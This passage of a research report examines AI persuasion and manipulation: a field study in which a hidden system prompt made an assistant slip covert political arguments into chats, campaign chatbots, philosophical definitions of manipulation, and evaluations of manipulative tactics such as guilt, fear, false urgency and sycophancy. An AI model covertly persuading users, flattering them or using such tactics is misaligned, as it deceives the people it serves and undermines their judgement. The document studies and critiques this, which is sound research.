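| Points on a five-point scale | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Percentage points in a yes-or-no vote on $1,500 a month | 1 (−1.6 to 3.7) | 21 (16.9 to 24.9) |

The covert effect was statistically significant in the one-sided test the researchers registered in advance, but it would be borderline in a two-sided test. The 1-point shift in the hypothetical vote could easily be chance. None of the seven weekly surveys during the eight weeks found an effect. Velez and colleagues compare the covert effect to the effect campaign advertisements have on opinions of candidates, which is also small.

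### Why one conversation did ten times as much

Some of the gap exists because many people in the covert group never met the argument. If those people were unaffected, then

effect on people reached = overall effect / share reached

Dividing the effect of 0.034 by the 60% who saw any mention gives about 0.057 standard deviations. The researchers got 0.068 by using the share who heard the assigned side argued, which was 51% among people who answered the final survey. Either way, limited exposure explains only about a factor of two. If the assistant had reached everyone, the covert arguments would still have had about a fifth of the effect of the open conversation.

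The covert arguments were also much shorter. The sentences that named basic income totaled about 54 words in a typical covert conversation and 212 in an open one. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, AI lost its lead over debaters when the researchers made it write less, so it isn't surprising that a passing remark persuades less than a long conversation.

Timing also exaggerates the gap. The researchers measured the open conversation's effect immediately, while people in the covert group might have heard their last argument weeks earlier. Among those whose conversations had given the assistant a chance to make its argument within a day of the final survey, the estimated effect of actually hearing it was about 0.14 standard deviations, twice the overall figure. This comparison isn't randomised, since people chose what to talk about. The researchers had planned another survey a month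 later but dropped it because the covert effect was so small, so nobody knows how much of the open conversation's effect would have lasted. If it had faded as GPT-4o's did in the 2025 study of 19 models, about 0.14 standard deviations would have remained after a month, which is roughly twice the covert effect on people reached rather than five times.

Velez and colleagues also see signs that hearing more covert arguments didn't move people's opinions further. They used people's earlier chats to predict how many openings for persuasion each person would offer. The third predicted to offer the most had 1.87 persuasive conversations on average, compared with 0.78 for the third predicted to offer the fewest, but the first group's opinions didn't move further. The test can't settle the matter, because if every persuasive conversation had the same effect, the first group would have moved only about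 0.03 standard deviations more than the other, a difference the study was too small to detect.

In the social media test described earlier, the favourable assistant moved opinion by 0.168 standard deviations, which shows that a hidden instruction can work through the same platform if people discuss the right topic. But that instruction was more forceful than the one about basic income. It told the assistant not to volunteer any harms and to steer web searches towards favourable sources, and it didn't limit the assistant to one mention. The larger effect could come from the stronger instruction as well as from the guaranteed topic. Most of the effect came from people becoming less convinced that social media is harmful, or that scientists think so. Nine weeks after the researchers removed the instruction, the effect had shrunk to 0.03, which is indistinguishable from zero.

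### Whether survey experiments overstate the risk

Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments "likely overstate the persuasive risk" that AI poses to democracies. Their evidence is strong for an assistant that slips political remarks into conversations about other subjects. They tried hard to find openings for such remarks, used a topic that fits many conversations, and still moved opinion very little.

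A separate test gives another reason to discount the survey results. Among 1,000 people on Prolific, open conversations about basic income moved opinion by 0.56 standard deviations with DeepSeek and 0.82 with Claude, compared with only 0.36 among the registered voters. The people who usually take part in these studies may be easier to persuade, although the two tests could have differed in other ways.

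The conclusion is less certain for conversations in which the user brings up politics. Survey experiments measure the effects of a persuasive conversation once it takes place, and a person who asks a chatbot to explain a ballot measure has started one. The covert assistant had to be brief even in those conversations. A company that slanted its chatbot's answers to political questions wouldn't need to look for chances to bring up politics, and the eight-week experiment didn't test that case.

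The study's other limits could lead it to overstate or understate how much chatbots persuade people. The researchers studied one issue with two models, and they paid people to use the assistant, which probably gave it more chances to persuade than it would normally get. They also expect smaller effects on a polarised issue or in a prominent election. But they changed only the system prompt, and a company could also train its model to persuade. Participants had also read in the consent form that they might encounter persuasive information, which may have put them on guard.

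Compared with the control group, people with the covert assistant rated it 0.12 standard deviations more biased and 0.13 more likely to be trying to persuade them. The instruction therefore changed people's opinion of the assistant more than their opinion of basic income. They were also less willing to recommend the assistant or keep using it, which the researchers see as a commercial deterrent. But the evidence for that deterrent is only what people said they would do, since they trusted the assistant as much as the control group did and sent about as many messages. The researchers also used a reward model for user preferences to score covert and openly persuasive replies. The covert replies scored 0.41 standard deviations higher, which suggests that training on user approval would discourage open persuasion more than covert persuasion.

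Covert persuasion has to appear in a chatbot's answers, so Velez and colleagues suggest that outsiders could detect it by regularly sending the same prompts and checking whether the answers change. This would work well for detecting a slant that every user gets, but outsiders would have to pose as users with different opinions to detect an assistant that argues against each user's own view.

### Small shifts across many users

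A tiny effect could still matter if it reached enough people. A shift of 1 percentage point among a billion users would be 10 million people, although the plausible range runs from 16 million in the opposite direction to 37 million in the same direction. This estimate also assumes that all billion users use their assistant as much as people who are paid to do so.

The shifts in the experiment wouldn't add up to a change in public opinion, either, because the assistant argued against whatever each person believed. A company that wanted more support for basic income would have to win over people who don't already support it, who made up about 40% of this sample. A 1-point shift among them would raise total support by 0.4 points. McQue reports that about half of American adults use chatbots, which would halve this to 0.2 points across the population. In a two-way race, a shift of 0.2 points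 from one side to the other would change the margin by 0.4 points, enough to affect the result in only the few elections that are that close.

A small number of open conversations could do as much. If 5% of users each had one, and it moved support by 21 points, total support would move by

0.05 × 21 = 1.05 percentage points

This assumes they all started on the other side. If only 40% did, as in the experiment, the result would again be about 0.4 points, so a real conversation with one user in twenty would have about the same immediate effect as eight weeks of covert remarks to everyone.

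Eight weeks is also short compared with the years that people may spend with an assistant. How far repeated arguments build up depends on how much of the effect survives until the next one:

long-run effect = effect of one conversation / (1 − share remaining at the next)

On average, people in the covert group had 1.2 conversations in which the assistant argued the assigned side, or about one every seven weeks. In the social media test, roughly 40% of the effect remained after that long. If arguments about basic income faded at the same rate, their combined effect would level off at about 1.7 times that of a single conversation. If an assistant argued its side every week, and 90% of each effect survived until the next argument, the total could reach ten times that of one conversation. But this assumes that people respond to the tenth repetition as they did to the first, and that they don't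 notice and switch to another assistant.

### How often people bring up politics

Politics makes up a small share of what people discuss with chatbots. Free Systems' *Mapping America’s Political Conversations with Claude* uses data that Anthropic released on conversations in April and May 2026. About 0.5% of American conversations with Claude concerned politics and public records, ranking 66th out of 189 subjects, level with home furnishing. Nearly half of these conversations produced an explanation, and only 3% ended in advice or a recommendation.

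Elections somewhat raise the share of conversations that are about politics. In eight states with primaries in May, the share rose from about 0.4% in April to 0.5% in May, but it barely changed in 22 states that voted later. Free Systems estimates that a primary increases political conversations by about 20%. Velez and colleagues cite an Anthropic analysis of 250,000 conversations from the last week of September, which found that 0.51% were about elections or voting. Requests for a voting recommendation made up 0.01%, or about 25 conversations. A broader category that includes public policy and social issues made up 5.75%.

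A small share of conversations can still involve many people. On the study's platform, 1,501 conversations, or 0.74% of the total during the eight weeks, concerned the midterm elections. With 3,160 users, that was almost one conversation for every two people, although probably some users had several and most had none. Claude is popular for work, so its users may discuss politics more or less often than people on other chatbots.

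Those who do ask may be unusually easy to influence. A commenter on the Free Systems post suggested that people ask about things they are unsure of, so an answer could affect their choice more than information they hadn't sought. Another reported using chatbots for county council races and other contests that get almost no news coverage. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes a Los Angeles voter, undecided in the mayoral primary, who wanted to stop the Republican, Spencer Pratt. Claude advised her to vote for the incumbent, Karen Bass, over Nithya Raman. Nothing in this case suggests that anyone had tuned Claude to favour Bass, but a company that had tuned its chatbot to favour a candidate would have reached an undecided voter just before she voted.

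Velez and colleagues argue the opposite, that people who raise politics with a chatbot are probably the most engaged and therefore the hardest to persuade. Both arguments could be right, but about different contests. A committed partisan may be certain about the Senate race but not know whom to choose for the county council. The experiments on voting fit this, since chatbots moved opinion much further on an unfamiliar ballot measure than on presidential candidates.

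### Familiarity, personal details and suspicion

An assistant that knows its user might persuade better than one that meets a person for the first time in a survey. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), a study by Google DeepMind researchers, tested how personalised models affect people, using relationship advice rather than politics. For five days, 992 people talked with a model for 15 to 20 minutes a day. One version remembered earlier conversations, another had a profile based on a long questionnaire, and a third knew nothing about the person.

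Repeated use changed how competent, useful and close the model seemed to people more than personalisation did. Personalisation did affect how willing people were to share information and seek advice. If politics works the same way, even an assistant without memory would seem more familiar over time, and memory would matter mainly because people reveal more to an assistant that has it. The study didn't measure political opinions, so it can't show whether familiarity makes a chatbot more persuasive. In the basic income experiment, the covert effect was 0.060 standard deviations among people who trusted the assistant beforehand and 0.021 among the rest, but that difference could be due to chance.

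Suspicion of political bias has a clearer effect, making chatbots less persuasive. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, measured this in the experiment on economic misconceptions mentioned earlier. Some of the 2,144 participants first read that ChatGPT had learned from sources skewed towards the party they opposed. In the strongest version, they also saw a photograph of Sam Altman with a politician from that party, either Donald Trump or Nancy Pelosi.

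Without a warning, agreement with the misconception fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. After the strong warning it fell by 0.86, so the warning cut persuasion by 28%, with a plausible range of 16% to 40%. The share of people who completely reversed their view was 34% without the warning and 22% with it. People who had read the warning wrote more and argued back more.

The warning still left almost three-quarters of the persuasive effect in place, so exposing a biased chatbot wouldn't make it harmless. It also weakened the effect of a chatbot that was telling people what most economists believe. A politician who calls every chatbot biased could therefore make voters less likely to be persuaded by accurate answers as well as slanted ones.

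### Chatbots in the 2026 campaigns

Campaigns in the 2026 midterms used persuasive chatbots openly, mostly by text message. Usually a person writes the first message and an AI takes over if the voter replies. NPR's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?* (2026) reported that one supplier, Convos, worked with ten campaigns in 2025 and with about fifty by July 2026. Its chatbots draw on campaign material such as the candidate's website and past remarks. In late October, CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* reported that a growing number of campaigns were using such tools, in some cases to change voters' minds. Ace Parsi, who called himself "personally pretty against AI", used them in his campaign for Congress as a Democrat in West Virginia.

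The best-documented case is the Wisconsin Supreme Court election in April. Defend Our Courts, a group supporting the liberal candidate Chris Taylor, used Convos to text more than 1.1 million voters it had identified as undecided. According to Wisconsin Public Radio's *Thousands of Voters Chatted with AI Bot Before WI Supreme Court Election* (2026), the message introduced its sender as a virtual assistant, and over 10,000 people (about 0.9%) responded. Deseret News (2026) says the conversations took place in less than three weeks.

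Even if every one of those conversations had been as persuasive as the open one about basic income, support among all the people texted would have risen by only about 0.2 percentage points (0.009 × 21), or roughly 2,100 voters. Taylor won by a wide margin, so we can't tell from her victory whether the chatbot helped.

Another company, Vector Political, reported a similar response. It told NPR that 2.5 million texts had led to 20,000 to 30,000 conversations, or about 1%, and that some people had talked to its chatbot for hours. These figures come from companies that sell the service, and they measure replies, not changed votes. The chatbots also record what voters care about, and campaigns can use that information in later messages, so a conversation may be useful to a campaign even if it persuades nobody.

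Campaigns in California and North Dakota must disclose in the first message that the voter is talking to a virtual assistant. Elsewhere the rules vary, and suppliers say many of their clients prefer not to reveal that they use the technology. Its use may therefore be more common than news reports show.

### The cost of a persuaded voter

Whether campaigns use chatbots widely will depend partly on the price. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, compared chatbots with video advertisements. In their first experiment, a conversation with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and a three-minute video each raised support for cheaper college tuition for illegal immigrants by about 13 percentage points, and by about 5 points five weeks later. The researchers then tried to recruit people for such conversations, and divided the cost of each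 by the lasting effect:

| Method | Cost per person | Assumed lasting effect | Cost per persuaded voter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot, through Facebook-style adverts on Meta | $3.68 | 5 points | $74 |
| The same, with $1 for taking part | $2.64 | 5 points | $53 |
| Chatbot, through Prolific | $2.39 | 5 points | $48 |
| Video advert on YouTube | $0.05 | 0.05 points | $100 |

*Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?* (Hedrih, 2026) reports that the journal version gives nearly the same range for chatbots, $48 to $75.

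The estimates don't establish that chatbots are cheaper than video adverts. People in a survey have to watch the video, so the researchers asked 12 experts how much of its effect would remain in real life, and used the lowest answer, 1%. They applied no discount to the chatbots, although people recruited through Meta engaged less than those from Prolific. With the experts' median answer, 14%, a video advert would cost about $7 per persuaded voter, far less than any of the chatbots. The table's price of 5 cents per view, which came from campaign professionals, is also much higher than Google's own prices for such adverts.

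When the researchers offered $1 for a conversation, 73 of the 8,253 people who saw the advert on Meta (0.9%) wrote at least two messages to the chatbot, about the same as the response rate to the texts in Wisconsin. Multiplying that rate by a lasting effect of 5 points gives an average of 0.04 points for each person who saw the advert, slightly less than the 0.05 points the researchers assumed for simply showing people a video.

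## How manipulation differs from persuasion and unintended influence

In the basic income experiment, one openly persuasive conversation moved opinion about ten times as far as eight weeks of hidden arguments. Most people would call only the hidden arguments manipulative, so manipulation can't just mean very effective persuasion. Philosophers disagree about what separates the two, and on some of their accounts a chatbot can't manipulate anyone unless a person intended it to.

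### What makes influence manipulative

Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation as hidden influence. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), they mean influence that people aren't aware of and couldn't easily become aware of. People can't discount influence they haven't noticed, as they can a salesman's praise when they know he is on commission. Hidden influence doesn't have to involve a lie. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, give the example of keeping someone off a plane by telling them about real, recent crashes.

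Guilt trips and nagging fit this account poorly, because the target usually knows what the other person wants. Companion apps that claim to be hurt when a user says goodbye use guilt openly. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum accept that such cases fall outside their definition. In their view, a person who notices a guilt trip and gives in has either acted on a bad reason or, if they couldn't resist, been coerced. The philosopher Radim Belohrad requires only that the influencer's motive is hidden. That would cover a companion app that professes love to sell subscriptions, but not a teenager who nags for a phone.

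*A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes manipulation from rational persuasion by how each influences people. It calls a model's output manipulative if the output is likely to change someone's behaviour, beliefs or preferences by exploiting cognitive biases or misrepresenting information, and is likely to degrade their decision-making. The definition requires neither secrecy nor intent. Rational persuasion relies on relevant facts, sound reasons and trustworthy evidence. One speaker can use both, like a fitness coach who explains the health benefits of exercise and also shames a client about their body.

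El-Sayed and colleagues also separate harm done by the process from harm done by the outcome. Manipulation interferes with a person's judgement even if they end up better off. Rational persuasion doesn't interfere with judgement, but it can still lead to a harmful outcome, for example if someone follows good nutrition advice and gives a child a meal the child is allergic to.

It is hard to say when an influence bypasses reasoning. If it has to do so completely, as people imagine subliminal advertising does, hardly anything counts as manipulation. If any appeal to feelings is enough, then graphic warnings about smoking and dressing up for a job interview are both manipulative. Some philosophers avoid this problem by defining manipulation as trickery that gives people false beliefs or emotions that don't fit the situation. On this view, an appeal to fear is acceptable when the danger is real.

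Philosophers who favour this account disagree about whether a belief has to be false in fact or only in the influencer's opinion. The difference matters for language models, which often get facts wrong. A model's honest mistake could be manipulative under the first standard, but under the second, a false claim is manipulative only if the model, or whoever instructed it, regards the claim as false.

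Other accounts require intent, though not always a plan to deceive. Marcia Baron argues that it's enough to want someone to do something and to be reckless about how one gets them to do it. Kate Manne describes Joan, who gives extravagant gifts to relatives who neglect her. She seems to be trying to make them feel guilty, although she doesn't consciously intend to.

### When nobody chose the effect

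In 2022 the Google engineer Blake Lemoine was checking the company's chatbot LaMDA for discriminatory language when he became convinced that it was sentient. *Artificial Influence* notes that Google did not intend to persuade him of this. Training can make such unintended effects systematic if, as Carroll and colleagues warn, a model learns to manipulate people because doing so wins approval or clicks.

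Cardiff University's *Can Machines Manipulate Us?* (2024) describes a hypothetical Instagram engineer who wants to show people videos and adverts that interest them. The algorithm measures interest by viewing time and clicks. After training, it shows people videos that call for insurrection, along with adverts for guns. Some viewers sympathise and others are horrified, but both keep watching. The engineer neither wanted nor expected this outcome.

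For those who think manipulation requires intent, *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) suggests looking at the intentions of the designers, the product or the user. It also suggests asking whether the harm was foreseeable, as in negligence cases. That test would cover a company that ignored warnings, but not one that had no way of knowing about the harm.

The system itself might also have something like intent. Carroll and colleagues propose that a system intends a behaviour if we can understand it as reasoning or planning about how that behaviour affects some objective. They say explicitly that such intent wouldn't relieve designers of responsibility. Researchers can test for it by changing the consequences of the system's actions and seeing whether its behaviour adapts. The experiment on snapshots of OpenAI's o3 was a test of this kind, but it used coding tasks and didn't examine influence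 on people.

The case for dropping the intent requirement is that viewers are affected in the same way whatever the engineer intended, spending hours on videos they wouldn't have chosen on reflection. Requiring intent could also reward ignorance, because a company that never investigated why people liked its chatbot could say it had manipulated nobody.

The usual objection to defining manipulation as influence that bypasses reasoning is that the definition covers far too much. The Cardiff article describes Daniel, who has been sober for three months and has left a relationship built on drinking. At dinner he sees a stranger who looks like his former partner, and he suddenly wants to get drunk. The stranger has changed Daniel's desires in a way that bypassed his reasoning, but plainly hasn't manipulated him.

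Jessica Pepp and three co-authors, who developed the intent-free view in their paper *Manipulative Machines*, reply by adding a condition. An influence that bypasses reasoning is manipulation only if its tendency to do so helps explain why it is there. Daniel's reaction doesn't explain why the stranger looks that way, but the algorithm shows the videos partly because they keep people watching longer than they would rationally choose.

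Pepp's condition also helps with a case that Carroll and colleagues raise. Suppose a system tries actions at random during training, and one happens to be covert, harmful and well rewarded. The first time, the action looks like an accident. If training then makes it more common because of its effect on people, the condition is met.

The condition is harder to apply to real products, because it depends on why a product behaves as it does, which outsiders rarely know. A companion app might give sulky replies to goodbyes only because it learned them from romantic fiction. In that case, the effect on users doesn't explain the replies, so they aren't manipulation in Pepp's sense. They become manipulation if the company then keeps whichever version loses the fewest users, though users have no way to tell that this has happened.

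Michael Klenk defines manipulation by a lack of concern for how one's influence works, so a designer can be at fault without wanting to mislead anyone. A company that rewards a model for thumbs-up clicks without checking how its answers earn them might meet this definition. *Manipulation, injustice, and technology* goes further, arguing that an injustice can explain manipulated behaviour even if nobody intended it.

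### Four questions and five cases

These accounts suggest four questions to ask about any case: whether someone intended the effect, whether it was hidden, whether it worked through false claims or exploited weaknesses, and whose interests it served. Most definitions leave out the last question because manipulation can benefit its target. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a man who manipulates a friend to stop her from going back to an abusive partner. But whose interests an influence serves still affects how wrong it is, and often indicates who had a reason to allow it.

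| Case | Did someone aim at the effect? | Was it hidden? | False claims or exploited weaknesses? | Whose interests? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update | OpenAI aimed at approval, but there is no sign that it wanted flattery | Users saw the praise but not the reward behind it | Yes, undeserved praise and support for rash impulses | OpenAI's, if people used ChatGPT more |
| AdLlama | Yes, Meta aimed at clicks | No, readers could see that these were adverts | Unknown | Meta's and the advertisers', and readers' if they wanted the product |
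| Persuasion reward model | Yes, researchers aimed at changes of opinion | Yes, until the end of the study | Partly, since some of the claims were inaccurate | The researchers' |
| Grok's inserted claims | Yes, someone edited the prompt | The instruction was hidden, but the claims were conspicuous | Yes, false claims of genocide | Probably those of whoever edited the prompt |
| Spreading personas | No known developer did, but some users spread them on purpose | Partly, since many manifestos stated their purpose | Yes, the claim that a chatbot had "awakened" | Unclear |

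The accounts disagree most about the GPT-4o update. If manipulation requires an intention to mislead, the update wasn't manipulative. It probably was by El-Sayed's definition, because undeserved praise misrepresents the quality of someone's idea and can impair their judgement. It also fits Klenk's account, since OpenAI released the update without a test for sycophancy. The hidden-influence account could support either conclusion, because users almost certainly noticed the praise but may not have noticed its effect on them. In the experiments by Rathje and colleagues, people considered sycophantic chatbots unbiased.

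AdLlama is almost the opposite case. Meta openly set out to increase clicks, but there is no evidence that it manipulated anyone. Click rates don't show whether the new adverts described products more clearly, which would be ordinary persuasion, or created a false sense of urgency, which would be manipulative under El-Sayed's definition.

Under the hidden-influence account, using the persuasion reward model secretly is enough to count as manipulation, even in a conversation where every fact was true. El-Sayed's definition would treat the accurate claims as rational persuasion and the inaccurate ones as possible manipulation, so one conversation could contain both. The participants had agreed to take part in a study, which makes using the system there easier to justify than using it in a public chatbot.

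Grok's claims about South Africa were deliberate and false, but they were too conspicuous to be hidden influence in the usual sense. Some philosophers reserve "manipulation" for influence that succeeds. On that view, the claims were at most attempted manipulation, since there is no evidence that they convinced anyone.

The personas could have manipulated people without any developer's involvement, but only if manipulation doesn't require intent. Even then, they would meet Pepp's condition only if they became common partly because they bypassed people's judgement. Papadopoulos and colleagues found that similar themes came mostly from the tendencies of the model that wrote the texts. The personas might therefore have harmed people without manipulating them in Pepp's sense, although users who deliberately deceived others could still be manipulators.

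### Measuring manipulative behaviour

In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026), Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues at Google DeepMind measured how often a model uses manipulative tactics and whether the tactics work. They recruited 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India for nine studies. Participants considered a public policy, an investment or a choice between two food supplements. A third read cards that favoured one option. The rest exchanged at least five messages with Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden instruction to argue for one side.

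In half of the conversations, the prompt gave Gemini a goal and told it to use specific manipulative tactics. The other prompt gave it the same goal but told it not to deceive people or invent information. The researchers then had another model check the conversations about public policy for eight tactics, including appeals to guilt or fear, false promises, false urgency and attempts to make people doubt their own perception. It found at least one tactic in 30.3% of Gemini's replies when the prompt called for manipulation, and in 8.8% with the other prompt.

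These are rates per reply, so the chance of meeting a tactic somewhere in a conversation is higher. If tactics appeared independently with probability p, the chance of at least one in five replies would be

1 − (1 − p)⁵

That gives 84% with the manipulative instructions and 37% without them. The true figures are probably lower, because tactics are likely to cluster in certain conversations.

Gemini always had a side to argue for and the control group didn't talk to a model, so neither figure is the rate for an ordinary chatbot. The 8.8% is closer to what might happen if a company or campaign gave a chatbot a goal and left it to choose its methods. Akbulut and colleagues define manipulation as deliberately getting round someone's capacity to reason, but their count measures wording rather than intent. A warning about a real danger can look much like an appeal to fear. The researchers checked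 their automated judge against 5,401 human annotations, but people can disagree about such cases too.

More manipulation didn't reliably lead to more influence. On public policy, both versions of Gemini changed people's beliefs more than the cards did, but their effects didn't differ significantly, although one version used manipulative tactics more than three times as often as the other. People who had talked to Gemini were also more willing to sign a petition, but not significantly more likely to donate part of their bonus. But the manipulative instructions did strengthen more people's existing views about the investments and reverse more people's preferences between the supplements.

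People tended to change their opinions less in conversations where Gemini appealed to guilt or fear, and more in those where it maligned other people or groups. Gemini may have appealed to guilt when someone was already resisting, so this doesn't show that guilt backfires. The results also differed between countries, especially between India and the other two, so findings from one country may not hold in another.

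Some researchers test models for manipulative behaviour without human participants. *DarkBench*, by Kran, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), applies the idea of "dark patterns", website designs that trick or pressure users, to chatbots. Its 660 prompts cover six patterns, including sycophancy, favouring the developer's own products and building a false sense of friendship to keep people coming back. Across 14 models, the pattern being tested for appeared in 48% of conversations on average. The rate was 79% for "sneaking", which means changing the meaning of a text while rewriting it, and 13% for sycophancy.

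Those models are old, and the prompts were designed to bring out the patterns, so the rates don't describe everyday use. The *FIGS* comparison found much more sycophancy in newer models, but in longer conversations with simulated users. Simulation can distort the results. In Google DeepMind's work, conversations with simulated users contained more manipulative tactics than conversations with people.

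These tests would miss influence that builds up over months. To detect it, Carroll and colleagues suggest asking people how much time they would like to spend on a service next month, and later whether they approve of how it has changed them. This would identify a chatbot that took up far more of their time than they wanted, even if none of its replies looked manipulative. But the company running the service would have to collect and publish answers that might embarrass it.

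### Limits in law and company policy

The European Union's AI Act has banned some manipulative AI since February 2025. Article 5 covers systems that use subliminal techniques or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques". The ban applies only if the system is intended to distort people's behaviour, or does so, by impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The system must also lead them to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made, in a way that causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm.

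The Act leaves some doubt about whether manipulation must be intentional. Franklin, Tomei and Gorman (2023), in *Strengthening the EU AI Act*, took "purposefully" in a draft of the law to refer to intent, which would exclude systems that manipulate people incidentally. But the final text also covers systems that distort behaviour without aiming to, and the preamble says that a company needn't have intended the harm. The ban covers deliberate manipulation that does serious damage. It covers engagement tuning only if the result meets all the ban's conditions, and the preamble says that lawful advertising isn't manipulative in itself.

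The requirement of significant harm will exclude many cases. *Manipulation and the AI Act* points out that when a platform keeps someone online against their wishes, they may miss only the chance to do the laundry, but the lost time can add up to years. Similarly, political influence that shifts opinion slightly may hardly harm any one voter, even if it changes the result of a close election.

Another part of the Act is more relevant to engagement tuning. Companies that offer general-purpose models in the EU generally have to document "what the model is designed to optimise for" and give this to the EU's AI Office on request. A reward for return visits would belong in that document. The public can't read it, but it could give a regulator the direct evidence of tuning that outsiders usually lack.

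The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, lists harmful manipulation among four risks that signatories must assess in their most advanced models. The others are cyberattacks, loss of control, and chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. The manipulation category mainly covers deliberate attempts to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or powerful decision-makers. Engagement tuning would fall under it only if it created a risk on that scale. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic signed the code, but Meta refused.

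OpenAI agreed to assess manipulation under the European code a few months after it removed persuasion from its own Preparedness Framework. Its limits on political campaigning still apply to customers who deliberately try to persuade voters, and its promise to put users' benefit ahead of the time they spend applies to engagement tuning, but OpenAI can change both policies.

Google DeepMind, by contrast, added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework, which sets thresholds for dangerous abilities, in September 2025. A model reaches the manipulation threshold if people could misuse it to systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, and severe harm would be likely to result. The threshold covers deliberate manipulation but not engagement tuning. Akbulut's studies expand on the tests that Google DeepMind ran on Gemini 3 Pro for the framework.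 For ethical reasons, those tests put only small bonuses at stake, so using them to judge whether a model could cause severe harm requires a large extrapolation.

American state laws on companion chatbots deal more with prolonged use than with persuasion. New York's law, in force since November 2025, requires companion services to tell users that they aren't talking to a human, both at the start of a conversation and at least every three hours after that. California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, requires a similar notice when a reasonable person might be misled into thinking the chatbot is human. If the operator knows that a user is a minor, the chatbot must also suggest a break at least every three hours. Both laws require procedures for users who express suicidal thoughts.

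These two laws address some effects of engagement tuning without restricting the training itself, and neither contains a general ban on deliberate manipulation. A companion app can therefore show every notice on time and still try to make users feel guilty when they say goodbye. An earlier version of California's bill would have required companies to prevent rewards at unpredictable intervals, a technique slot machines use to keep people playing, but legislators removed that provision.
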